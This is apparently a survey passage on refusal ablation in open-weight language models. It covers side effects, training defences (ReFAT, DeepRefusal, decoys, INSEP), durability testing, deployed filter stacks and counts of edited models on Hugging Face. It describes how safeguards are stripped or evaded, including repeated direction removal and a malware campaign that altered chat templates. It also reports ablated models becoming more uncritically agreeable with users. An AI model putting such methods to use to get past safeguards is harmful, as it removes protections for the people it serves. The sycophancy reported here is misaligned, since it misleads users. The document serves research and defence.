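Before collecting the data, Fafuła registered three predictions. The results confirmed the first, that edited models would be more optimistic. The second, that they would less often state a confidence of 0.45 or below, failed because such answers made up at most 0.2% of any model's decisions. Gemma gave none before or after the edit. After seeing the data, he raised the limit to 0.60 and found that Gemma gave answers at or below it more often after the edit, contrary to his prediction.

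The third prediction was that edited models would use fewer words of doubt. Fafuła had promised to set the word list in advance but wrote it afterwards, so he treats this result as exploratory. The result also depended on which words were counted. When concessions such as "although" and "despite" were included, edited Gemma expressed slightly more doubt than the original.

The study used a single task, in Polish, with the model playing a research director, so it can't show that edited models are more optimistic in general. They may have become more agreeable, or just more inclined to recommend buying in this role. Testing two model families was enough to show that confidence can rise or fall after the edit, but not how often it does either. The study also had no control edit that removed a random direction, like the one David and Gervais used, so changing the weights in some other way might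 have had a similar effect.

### Other changes in published models

Fafuła first ran the edited Gemma with an outdated chat template that its publisher had included. The template garbled the standing instructions with brackets and line-break codes, while the original Gemma received them intact. Differences between the two models could therefore have come from the template rather than the edit, so he discarded the edited model's entire run and collected its 5,400 decisions again with the original template.

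An earlier pilot had a similar problem because its original and edited models were compressed using different methods, which store weights with fewer digits. In the pilot, the edit appeared to remove low-confidence answers, but with uncompressed models, edited Gemma gave more of them than the original.

Fafuła found the template problem by checking whether both models in a pair received the same tokens. He also compared their configuration files and tokenizers. These checks can't show how the publisher changed the weights, and the publisher has not fully described its procedure.

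Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, compared two edited models with their originals, one block of weights at a time. In an edited version of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, 100 of 843 blocks differed, and in an edited Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, 144 differed. Every block that differed was one the publishers had said they changed.

This check also has limits, because fine-tuning confined to the same blocks would have passed it. In the edited Qwen, 89 of the changed blocks also had higher numerical precision than before. Bolt's publisher reports that rounding undid about half of the edit in 28 blocks. A study of a downloaded model therefore tests all the publisher's changes together, and attributing a difference to the refusal direction requires more evidence.

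### Political answers in two Chinese scripts

Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, tested whether an "uncensored" model is also free of political bias, using 22 pairs of opposing statements. In most pairs, one statement matched the position of the Republic of China (Taiwan) and the other matched that of the People's Republic of China. Other pairs concerned the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, and three control pairs concerned other countries.

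Each model judged the statements in English and in Traditional Chinese, the script used in Taiwan. It also judged them in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, after software had converted the characters without changing the wording. The score for $n$ pairs is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[P(\text{yes to Taiwan's side}) - P(\text{yes to Beijing's side})\big].$$

If a model's probability of answering yes is 90% for the first statement and 20% for the second, its score on that pair is +0.7. The table shows the scores for the 16 pairs on Taiwan's status.

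| Model | Traditional | Simplified | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt, original | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| Bolt, edited | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 |
| Qwen, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, edited | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |

In both model families, the gap between Simplified and Traditional Chinese was about as wide after the edit as before. The edit did reduce Qwen's refusals on 243 open questions from 26, most of them about 1989, to none. Edited Qwen still agreed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic, with a probability of 98% in Simplified Chinese and about 80% in the other two versions. Every model scored above 0.9 on the control pairs in every script, so poor reading of Simplified Chinese doesn't explain the gap.

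The bias may come from the models' training text. In a sample of 740,000 Chinese web documents, those in Simplified script that mentioned Taiwan used Beijing's political vocabulary 3.7 times as often as those in Traditional script. Removing refusals would not remove associations learned from such text.

However, Qwen's political answers changed. Its scores rose in all three versions, and it used the phrase "an inalienable part of China" or a close variant in 115 of 243 answers, down from 166. Ko suggests that Qwen learned some of these political responses together with its refusals, so the edit weakened both.

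The edit affected Bolt differently, making it more likely to agree with both sides. The original had refused only one open question, so there was little refusal to remove. In Traditional Chinese, the probability of agreeing that Taiwan is a country rose from 22% to 51%, and the probability of agreeing that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic rose from 42% to 60%. A small pilot had found only the second increase, so the edit seemed to have exposed a hidden sympathy for Beijing until the paired statements showed that agreement rose for both claims.

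Ko tested one edit of each of two heavily compressed model families, which is too few to show how often an edit shifts political answers. The results do show that a model can stop refusing and keep a strong bias. Ko discloses a personal position on Taiwan's status and reports the results under alternative wordings. Naming the state "the Republic of China (Taiwan)" raised every model's score, but the gap between scripts remained.

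### Disclaimers, agreement and saying no

Removing a refusal direction stopped the model in the Swiss study from refusing, but the model still added disclaimers, such as a warning that a passage was disturbing. The share of answers with disclaimers fell only from 7.9% to 5.1%. Wuhrmann and colleagues consider these disclaimers a problem too, because court staff could see them as attempts to influence the staff's judgment of a case. Some of the remaining disclaimers may be attached to translations that the original model had refused to produce.

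In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested for a wider range of side effects. They ablated refusal in three models with 2 to 8 billion weights and measured changes in bias, honesty, reasoning, moral judgement and behaviour towards users. Reasoning hardly changed. The most consistent harm was to social behaviour, as the edited models agreed with users more uncritically and did more to prolong conversations. Moral judgement barely changed in Qwen2.5-7B but became much worse in Llama-3.1-8B, consistent with the losses Reblitz-Richardson measured in the same model.

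In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), researchers added a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the activations of Gemma 3 27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Ablating refusal raised correct detections from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from zero to 7.3%. The researchers had expected an increase because they suspected that post-training teaches models to deny having thoughts, much as it teaches them to refuse.

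The edit may weaken a general tendency to say no, which could explain several of these results. Bolt agreed with more statements, Gemma denied fewer injected thoughts, and the models tested by Siu and colleagues contradicted users less. It could also explain the TruthfulQA losses, since many of the benchmark's questions require rejecting a false premise. But edited Qwen became less likely to agree with Beijing's statements, so this can't be the whole explanation. Nobody has tested it across all these tasks in one model.

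### Why removing one direction changes other behaviour

One reason for side effects is that a single direction can carry more than one feature, because the directions for different concepts overlap. Siu and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation of their results, not as something they showed. The algebra of ablation makes the consequence clear. If $o$ is a direction of length one for another trait, such as optimism, then removing $r$ changes the projection onto $o$ to

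$$o \cdot x' = o \cdot x - (r \cdot x)(o \cdot r).$$

In the toy case, $r$ = (0.6, 0.8) and $x$ = (2, 1), so $r \cdot x$ = 2. If $o$ is (1, 0), its overlap with $r$ is 0.6, and the edit lowers the projection from 2 to 0.8. If $o$ is (0, −1), the overlap is −0.8, and the edit raises the projection from −1 to 0.6. The same edit can therefore weaken a trait in one model and strengthen it in another, depending on the angle between the two directions. This could explain why confidence fell in Gemma and rose in Qwen. Fafuła proposes testing this by comparing the directions inside each model.

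Direct overlap with the refusal direction can't explain every side effect of ablating it. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the main direction that separated detected from undetected concepts was almost perpendicular to the refusal direction, with a cosine of −0.09. Ablation must have affected detection some other way, perhaps through later layers.

The second reason is that a difference in means is an imperfect estimate. Harmful and harmless requests also differ in topic and style, and the average difference includes anything that separates the two sets. Cristofano (2026), in *Surgical Refusal Ablation*, writes it as

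$$d = s + \sum_k \alpha_k a_k,$$

where $s$ is the refusal signal and each $a_k$ is a direction for something else, such as logic, coding or a style of phrasing, present in the amount $\alpha_k$. In one small Qwen model, the raw difference had a cosine of −0.22 with his logic direction and +0.18 with his coding direction. He estimated these unwanted parts and subtracted most of them before ablating what was left. If $d$ is (3, 4) and the coding direction is (1, 0), for example, removing the whole overlap leaves (0, 4).

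The table compares the usual edit with the cleaned one. Drift is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, but computed on encyclopedia text and with the models swapped in the formula.

| Model | Refusals left, usual → cleaned | Drift, usual → cleaned |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0% → 0% | 0.622 → 0.018 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0% → 0% | 2.088 → 0.044 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42% → 2% | 1.337 → 0.016 |
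| Ministral-3B | 0% → 2% | 0.097 → 0.018 |
| Ministral-14B | 12% → 0% | 0.723 → 0.026 |

Much of the disturbance from the usual edit therefore seems avoidable. It is less certain that the cleaning itself reduces the disturbance, because Cristofano's method also repeats the edit, each time improving the direction with the requests that the model still refuses. His tests of mathematics and code compare the cleaned models only with the originals, so they don't show that the usual edit harmed those abilities. They also measure how well a model predicts solutions, not whether it can produce them. He did not test optimism or agreement.

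A simpler remedy would be to choose harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones, so that topic cancels out. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* describes a failed attempt to do this with 481 harmful prompts in nine categories. The harmless prompts for hacking, for example, were about defending networks. Topic may therefore be hard to separate from the signal needed for the edit.

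Another experiment suggests that topic plays a smaller part. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* rewrote 32 prompts to call for a different kind of refusal on the same topic, then computed a new direction from them. Adding this direction to Gemma 2 9B changed the reasons the model gave for refusing. The paper concluded that such directions mainly track the reason for a refusal. But the direction was added at high strength, which could hide a small topic component. Ablation would remove any such component on every request, including harmless ones on the same topic.

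## Training experiments that make refusal harder to edit out

Young found that some newer models still refuse more often after an edit than their predecessors do, but the models differed in too many ways to show whether safety training was the reason. Researchers can test this by training copies of one model in different ways and applying the same edit to each. In several such experiments, the edit removed most refusals from one copy and few from another, so the effect of ablation depends on how a model learned to refuse.

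Refusal can also become easier to ablate over the course of a model's ordinary training. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, compared the published stages of OLMo 2 1B on 60 harmful requests. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all of them and already had a working refusal direction, but ablation reversed far fewer refusals than it did after preference optimisation. Before ablation, the model refused about equally often at both stages. The stages used different data as well as different methods, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the difference.

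### Refusing while the direction is suppressed

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) based *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* on the finding that four kinds of jailbreak prompt all moved a model's activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. Most stopped working when the researchers reset the component along that direction to its usual value for harmful requests. A model that could refuse without the direction might therefore resist both jailbreaks and ablation.

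Their method, ReFAT, fine-tunes a model on harmful requests paired with refusals. In some training passes, it removes the refusal direction from the model's activations and still trains the model to produce the refusal. If $p$ is the share of passes with the direction removed, the error for a request $x$ and a refusal $y$ is

$$-p\,\log P(y \mid x,\ \text{direction removed}) \;-\; (1-p)\,\log P(y \mid x).$$

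The first term is low only if the model can refuse without the direction. Training changes the activations, so the method recomputes the direction every few steps. It also trains on helpful answers to harmless requests, with the direction left in place, to keep the model from refusing everything.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, used the same idea in a method called DeepRefusal. They computed the direction once, before training, and removed it at randomly chosen layers and tokens. They also started some training answers with a harmful opening that the model had to turn into a refusal.

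The table shows attack success after directional ablation, meaning the share of harmful requests that the edited model answered harmfully. The middle column is a control in which the researchers trained the model on the same refusals without suppressing the direction.

| Method and model | Original model | Ordinary refusal training | Training with the direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReFAT, Llama-3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
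| ReFAT, Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| ReFAT, Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |
| DeepRefusal, Llama-3 8B | 92.5% | 83.5% | 0.2% |
| DeepRefusal, Llama-2 7B | 90.4% | 73.3% | 36.9% |
| DeepRefusal, Gemma 7B | 78.9% | 77.5% | 0.0% |

In Llama-3, extra refusal examples alone made little difference, so most of the gain came from suppressing the refusal direction. But in ReFAT's Gemma experiment, ordinary refusal training produced more than half of the improvement. The ReFAT and DeepRefusal studies used different requests and judges, and slightly different edits, which is probably why the same unprotected Llama-3 scored 53.3% in one and 92.5% in the other. DeepRefusal's lower numbers therefore don't show that it is the better method.

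Ablation still changed how the ReFAT model began its answers. When asked how to steal someone's identity, the original Llama-3 under ablation called it "a sneaky question" and listed steps. The ReFAT model under ablation also opened with a joke, but then declined. Its refusal seems not to have depended on the usual formal opening.

The two studies had conflicting results from recomputing the refusal direction during training. When Xie and colleagues recomputed it in Llama-3, the attack success rate was 75.8%, compared with 0.2% with a fixed direction, and they found the recomputed direction unstable. Yu and colleagues had recomputed it in the same model with good results. Whether recomputing helps evidently depends on training details that neither group isolated.

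Suppressing the direction more often during training also made the model refuse more harmless requests. When Xie and colleagues never suppressed it, their Llama-3 model refused 20.0% of a set of harmless prompts and gave harmful answers 77.7% of the time after ablation. With a suppression probability of 0.5, it refused 28.5% of the harmless prompts and gave harmful answers 3.3% of the time after ablation. When they always suppressed the direction, the model refused 49.5% of the harmless prompts and gave no harmful answers after ablation.

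Both methods suppress only one direction at a time, so a model could come to depend on another direction that someone could then remove. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training in rounds to avoid this. Each round finds the next direction that controls refusal and trains another refusal mechanism. The goal is a model with several directions that can each produce a refusal when the others are suppressed.

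### Longer refusals and varied openings

Another group of experiments changes what the model writes when it refuses. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, suspected that short, formulaic refusals create a concentrated signal that is easy to remove. They had GPT-4o respond to 4,289 harmful requests with longer refusals that gave a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and an ethical reason. For example, the response to a request for ways to forge email addresses briefly explained email spoofing before declining to help. They fine-tuned three models on these refusals and 5,711 ordinary examples, then computed and removed each trained model's new refusal direction.

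| Model | Original: refused before → after ablation | Trained on long refusals: refused before → after ablation | Trained model: coherent answers after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100% → 20.7% | 100% → 92.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% → 15.1% | 100% → 90.9% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% → 13.6% | 100% → 96.7% | 96.2% |

Ablation reduced refusal by at most 9.1 points in the trained models, compared with 78 to 80 points in the originals. It also did more damage to the trained models. The trained Llama-2's MMLU score fell from 46.4 to 41.8, while the original's fell by less than a point. The researchers suggest that refusal had become more entangled with the model's general abilities, so removing refusal damaged those abilities too.

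The result may be weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, an automatic judge measured refusal by labelling answers safe or unsafe, so a garbled answer, or one that gave only the neutral overview, could count as a refusal. Second, the main comparison was with the original models rather than with copies trained on the same requests and short refusals. In ReFAT's Gemma experiment, ordinary refusal training alone cut attack success from 92.8% to 44.2%, so extra training may explain part of the gain here too.

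Labunets offers an explanation of why stock refusals are easy to remove, which concerns their first token. When training makes a token $r$ more probable as the start of an answer, it pushes the last layer's activation $h$ in the direction

$$w_r - \sum_k p_k w_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the vector that the model uses to score token $k$, and $p_k$ is the probability it currently gives that token. If every refusal in the training data starts with "I", $w_r$ is the same in every example, and training pushes all harmful requests in much the same direction. If some refusals start with "Sorry" and others with "Helping", the pushes differ.

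Labunets measures concentration with the stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that share a set of changes about equally. For the first tokens of refusals, it is one divided by the share of the most common token. It equals 1 if all refusals start with the same token, about 1.7 if 60% do, and 16 if refusals use 16 first tokens equally often. In OLMo 2 1B, the activation differences between harmful requests and the harmless average had stable ranks of only about 1 to 3.

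Labunets then fine-tuned copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, varying only the number of different openings the refusals used (1, 4, 8, 12 or 16), and stopped training each copy once it refused at least 60% of the time. Copies trained with more openings had activations with a higher stable rank, and removing one direction reversed fewer of their refusals. Because the questions were the same for every copy, their topic can't explain the difference.

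Varied openings could also explain part of the result with long refusals. A refusal that starts with an overview of the topic has a different first token for different requests, and this variation may matter more than the refusal's length or the ethical reason it gives. Nobody has separated these effects. The evidence about openings comes from removing a single direction from one very small model. Labunets did not test removing several directions, and considers varied openings unlikely to be a complete defence.

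### Safety examples from the start of training

The experiments so far added refusals to finished models. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* examines models that already had safety material in the long first phase of training. It uses versions of SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion weights, that differ in four ingredients:

- a filter that keeps only text rated safe;
- unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary ones;
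- tags that mark text as harmful or safe; and
- conversations in which the assistant refuses.

The researchers removed one direction from each version and tested it on 50 harmful requests before and after the edit. The version trained on filtered and rewritten text refused the most requests before the edit but complied with many of them afterwards. Adding either tags or refusals to the training reduced this drop in refusals, and the version that combined filtering, rewriting, tags and refusals changed least. A high refusal rate before the edit was therefore a poor predictor of the rate afterwards.

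However, the edit in this study was probably weaker than usual. It subtracted the mean from each set of activations, harmful and harmless, before searching for a direction, which removes the difference in means that most other edits target. Qwen3 lost no refusals in the study, whereas Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, got harmful answers from an ablated Qwen3 8B about 91% of the time. The SmolLM2 versions can still be compared with one another, but the best of them might refuse much less often under a stronger edit.

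### Decoys and overlapping activations

Muhamed and colleagues try to mislead the calculation that finds the refusal direction. Their defence is a later edit to the weights rather than further training of the model. It rewrites a few neurons that contribute little to the model's output so that each reads the refusal signal $a$, the projection of an activation onto the refusal direction, and adds

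$$s\,\beta\,a^2\,\sigma(\beta a)\,u$$

to the residual stream. Here $u$ is a decoy direction at right angles to the refusal direction, $s$ and $\beta$ set the strength, and $\sigma$ is a function that rises from 0 to 1. When $a$ is negative, the neuron adds almost nothing. When it is large and positive, doubling the signal roughly quadruples the decoy, so harmful requests receive much more of it than harmless ones.

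In the earlier toy example, the difference in means was (3, 4), which is five steps along the refusal direction (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the decoy moves harmful requests 12 steps along (0.8, −0.6) and does not move harmless ones. The difference becomes (12.6, −3.2), and its cosine with the refusal direction is 5/13, or about 0.38. By the researchers' account, ablating this new direction removes mostly the decoy.

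In Llama-3 8B, the decoys reduced attack success from 85.1% to 1.8% under ordinary directional ablation. When an automated search tried 200 versions of the weight edit, the decoys reduced attack success from 88.7% to 18%. Random decoys at right angles to the refusal direction left attack success at 72.3% under ordinary ablation, so the researchers had to optimise the decoys to mislead the estimate.

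*Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) replaces the refusal signal with small random patterns and adjusts later layers to respond to them as they did to the original signal. This raised the refusal score after ablation, where higher means more refusal, from 5.7 to 7.8 in Llama-3 8B and from −16.0 to −1.3 in Gemma 2 9B. The Gemma model's GSM8K accuracy dropped from 56% to 34%.

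Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, use training to make the activations for harmful and harmless requests overlap. They measure the separation between the two sets as

$$d = \frac{(m_{\text{harmful}} - m_{\text{harmless}})^2}{v_{\text{harmful}} + v_{\text{harmless}}},$$

where each $m$ is a set's average projection onto the difference in means and each $v$ is the variance of its projections. With averages of 6.4 and 1.4, $d$ is 12.5 if both variances are 1, but only 0.5 if both are 25. Erasing the difference altogether could also erase refusal, so the training rewards the model for reproducing its original refusals and its original answers to harmless requests. In Qwen2.5 7B, the average harm score after ablation, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.05 with this training and 0.80 without it.

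A model that resists small edits may also be harder to repair. If refusal is spread widely enough to survive ablation, an edit that removes only false refusals, such as the one by Wang and colleagues, might stop working. Nguyen and colleagues want refusal that does not depend on a few fragile components, does not reduce the model's general ability, and can still be corrected through small, targeted edits. None of the three ordinary training methods they compared met all of these goals.

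### When the test changes

A defence usually does well in the tests its own developers choose. ReFAT had seemed to solve much of the problem in Llama-3, but when Muhamed and colleagues tested a published version of that model against several edits, it resisted one and had almost no protection against another. The table gives attack success for Llama-3 8B. RepBend is another training method that changes how a model represents harmful requests. The last column gives the worst result when the testers recomputed the refusal direction after each removal, up to eight times.

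| Defence | One direction removed | Automated search | Direction recomputed repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | not reported |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 58% |
| Decoys | 1.8% | 18.0% | 65% |

The 65% for decoys comes from a version designed to resist the removal of several directions. Every defence in the table looks effective in the first column, but none does in the last. ReFAT's 60% may overstate how well it resists repeated removal, because its answers were often of such low quality that some could have counted as harmless for that reason.

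Brugere and colleagues compared seven defences, including their own, on eight models, using an overall score that accounts for such damage. The score is the product of three numbers: one minus the average harm score, the lowest of three measures of answer quality, and the share of MMLU accuracy that the model kept. Truong's method cut the average harm score of Qwen2.5 7B to 0.06, but only 53% of the model's answers addressed the question, and the model kept 85% of its MMLU accuracy. Its overall score was about 0.94 × 0.53 × 0.85 = 0.42, below the undefended model's 0.47. On five of the eight models, ReFAT scored lower than the undefended version.

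Their own method came first on average, but the edits they tested mostly computed the refusal direction from requests that overlapped the method's training data. They did not test directions optimised against the finished model. They also retrained the rival methods with published default settings, which may not suit every model, so an independent test could change the ranking again.

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reached a similar conclusion from case studies of safeguards meant to survive changes to a model's weights. They found such safeguards very hard to evaluate and warned that a test can easily make them look more durable than they are. They recommended that developers limit their claims to narrowly defined threats they have examined thoroughly.

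Much of the earlier work concerned fine-tuning. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presented its method as the first to withstand its developers' rigorous testing. But *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) showed that safeguards of this kind could fail without any fine-tuning. Simple, well-known methods raised attack success from below 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model and the test. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* likewise argues that testing only against harmful fine-tuning is incomplete, because users can change a model's prompts or activations with less effort.

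The studies of DeepRefusal, decoys and overlapping activations tested resistance to ablation but not to fine-tuning. Anyone who can download a model can use either method to remove refusal, so a defense against ablation alone may only lead them to fine-tune the model instead.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

All these defences are meant to keep a model unwilling to use knowledge it has. A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model knows less about the subject. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) studies this approach as a safeguard for open-weight models. *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a forum post, calls it the biggest advance so far in resistance to tampering. According to the post, ordinary refusal training fails after a few steps of hostile fine-tuning, while the best-known method of training a model to resist tampering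 lasts for hundreds.

Filtering the training data doesn't make a model's refusals durable. In the SmolLM2 experiment, the version trained only on text rated safe still lost refusals after ablation. Filtering can limit how useful the answers are once the refusals are gone, because ablation can't restore missing knowledge. Fine-tuning or a detailed prompt could supply some of that knowledge, though.

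## Refusals in the model and filters in deployed products

The defences in the previous section protect refusals that the model itself produces. A company that runs a model for its customers can also block requests in other ways, most of which operate outside the weights, so refusal ablation does not affect them. The practical effect of ablation therefore depends on which other safeguards the product has.

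### One request through a hosted product

Suppose a customer asks a hosted chatbot how to make a nerve agent. A full set of safeguards has six stages, though some products leave one out or combine two.

| Stage | What happens | Does refusal ablation change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Account rules | The company decides who may use the product, and on what terms | No |
| System prompt | Software puts the operator's standing instructions before the request | No |
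| Input filter | A separate program checks the request | No |
| Model | The model answers or declines | **Yes** |
| Output filter | A separate program checks the answer | No |
| Monitoring | The company searches past conversations for misuse | No |

A company can set account rules that apply before a customer types anything. It can ask for proof of identity, ban people who broke its terms, or give some customers more freedom than others. The *GPT-5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a programme in which customers working on biodefence and the life sciences can apply for a less restricted version of the model.

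The system prompt reaches the model as text, so it works only to the extent that the model follows it. It can still affect the model's behavior after an edit, as it did for the Llama-2 models that Arditi and colleagues tested.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one design for the two filters. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and had a language model generate training examples from it. They then trained one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. The second rescores the answer after each token, so it can cut off a dangerous answer partway through.

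Between the two filters, the model computes its answer. Learned refusal acts only here, because the weights that produce it belong to the model.

OpenAI also checks conversations with GPT-5 in two steps. A fast classifier picks out those about biology, and a slower reasoning model decides whether the answer is safe to show. The company can later ban an account based on its past conversations.

These stages can be hard for customers to tell apart. A short apology may come from the model or from a filter that blocked the model's answer.

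### How much the filters add

The chance that a harmful request gets a harmful answer through a product is roughly

$$P = a \times c \times b,$$

where $a$ is the share of harmful requests that the input filter lets through, $c$ is the share of those that the model answers harmfully, and $b$ is the share of those answers that the output filter lets through. Refusal ablation raises $c$. It leaves both filters as they were.

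Anthropic's tests give a rough idea of the sizes. Sharma and colleagues ran 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without the filters, 86% succeeded, so the model's own refusals stopped only 14%. With the filters, 4.4% succeeded. Since $c$ was 0.86, the two filters together let through

$$a \times b = \frac{0.044}{0.86} \approx 0.051,$$

or about one in twenty of the attempts that would have worked on the model alone. If someone had removed every refusal from the model and the filters had kept working equally well, the success rate would have risen only from 4.4% to 5.1%. That is arithmetic, and nobody ran the experiment. An edited model might write answers that the output filter finds easier to catch, or harder.

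The filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and blocked an additional 0.38 percentage points of ordinary traffic. In a public test in February 2025, four people got past all eight levels of a filter-protected demonstration, one of them using the same jailbreak at every level.

The line between model and filter is less clear in a later design, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which combines classifiers that read the text with small probes that read the model's activations. If the company edited its own model, the probe's inputs would change, and the probe might need retraining. The probe still belongs with the filters because it has its own weights and the company's software acts on its output.

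### What a customer can change

Refusal ablation requires access to a model's activations or weights, which customers of a hosted product don't have. They send text and receive text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few likely tokens. A refusal direction from an open-weight model wouldn't help them, because they can't modify the hosted model to subtract it.

The company can edit its own model, and so could anyone who stole the weights. A customer who buys fine-tuning can sometimes use it to weaken refusals, but the company can inspect the training examples first. Everyone else can only reword their requests to try to get past refusals, which is called jailbreaking, and the filters also screen for that.

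*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares the two situations. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, is strong at building working cyberattacks. In simulated tests at Anthropic, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques did not succeed against "safeguarded" Claude models.

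The comparison is between GLM-5.3, a model that anyone can modify, and Claude, a product with several layers of safeguards around its model. Anthropic, which develops Claude, competes with Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3. The comparison can't show that Claude learned to refuse more firmly than GLM-5.3 did, because Claude was tested with those safeguards in place. That distinction hardly matters to someone planning an attack, since they could use Claude only as a product.

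### When someone runs the model alone

OpenAI called the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) a "model card" rather than a "system card" because other people would build the systems around these open-weight models. It warns that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past their refusals, and that OpenAI could then neither add protections nor withdraw access. Developers who want the protections of OpenAI's own products may have to build those protections themselves.

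OpenAI, for example, did not train the models to keep harmful content out of their chains of thought, and advises developers to filter or summarise this text before users see it. In October 2025 the company also released open-weight models that check content against a policy the developer writes. A developer can add such a filter to any model, but a person who runs the model at home can leave it out.

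That person also chooses the system prompt, or uses none, and has no account to lose. Nobody else reads the conversations. WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, reports that the companies behind open-weight models "have no idea how they're being used". In the formula above, $a$ and $b$ are both 1, so the result depends only on the model.

After Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama-3 8B, a classifier rated 85% of the model's answers to harmful requests unsafe, up from 3%.

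| Unsafe answers that reach the user | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Model run alone | 3% | 85% |
| Same model behind filters that let through 5.1% | 0.15% | 4.3% |

The second row is hypothetical, because it borrows the filters' results from tests on a different model, but it still shows that the edit's effect depends on where the model runs. Behind good filters, the edit removes one of several layers of protection. On a private computer, it removes the only one, so "guardrails removed" is a fair description of the result, even though the edit never touched a filter.

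Rambhatla, from the TamperBench team, says in the University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* that no current defence seems able to ensure that a model stays safe once anyone can download it. The analyst Mitch Ashley says in Techstrong's *Free software easily strips guardrails from Meta, Google's open AI models* that safety controls "are not durable if they can be stripped after release". Neither treats this as a reason to stop publishing weights. Rambhatla calls open models essential to research and accountability, and Ashley asks companies to track where a modified model came from and to monitor it while it runs.

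The argument is weaker for the largest models, because few people can run them alone. KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) puts the minimum for that model at 217 GB. By contrast, Guézennec's *IA sans censure (abliterated)* (2026) describes running small edited models in training courses on a PC with 8 GB of graphics memory. Anyone who can't afford the hardware for a large model has to use it through a host, which can add account rules, filters and monitoring.

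### Counting edited models

Most people who share edited models do so on Hugging Face, the largest public platform for AI models. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article for the newsletter *Transformer*, Stokel-Walker (2026) reports that in July the platform hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic". "Heretic" is the name of an automated editing tool.

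The number shows that people commonly and openly publish such models. It doesn't count the models that have lost their refusals, because publishers choose the tags themselves and nobody has to test a model before tagging it. One publisher reports that, in its own tests, an edited GLM-5.3 still refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. The edited models that Young tested also varied widely in how much they still refused.

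The tags also mix techniques, since many "uncensored" models are fine-tuned and some "abliterated" ones had further training after the edit.

A count of entries on the platform also overstates the number of distinct edits, because publishers often upload the same model several times, at different levels of compression, to fit different computers. A single research project can add dozens of entries. Young, for example, released most of the 42 edited models from his comparison. But a count of tags misses edited models whose publishers described them in other words, and those that people made at home and never uploaded.

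Guézennec found 8,159 models with the word "abliterated" in September 2026. That is about a quarter more than *Transformer* counted in July, even though *Transformer* counted three words and he counted only one. The number of models may have grown that quickly in two months, and he may also have searched names where the earlier count used tags. Because the methods differed, the two figures can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

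Against the whole platform, both numbers are small. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories in November. If about 6,500 of them were edited models, that would be

$$\frac{6{,}500}{3{,}273{,}389} \approx 0.2\%.$$

A small share is weak evidence about use, however, because a few popular models can account for most downloads. Download counts are also an uncertain measure of use. Düzgün found five repositories with hidden malware that had been downloaded 2,428 times, and these downloads appear in the headline as "victims". One person can download a file twice, an automated system can copy it without anyone opening it, and a company can download it once and serve it to thousands of customers.

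A tag also doesn't show whether a model file contains malware. In the main malware campaign, the attackers first hid a program at the end of the model file. They later changed the chat template, the markers that software puts around each message, so that the model would print the command to unpack the program. A person who downloads an edited model gets whatever else the publisher put in the file, and no hosting company checks it first.

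### What the platform forbids

Hugging Face's content policy, as Stokel-Walker describes it, prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Removing a model's refusals makes it more useful for those purposes and for many others, so it is hard to tell whether the policy prohibits an edited model with no stated purpose.

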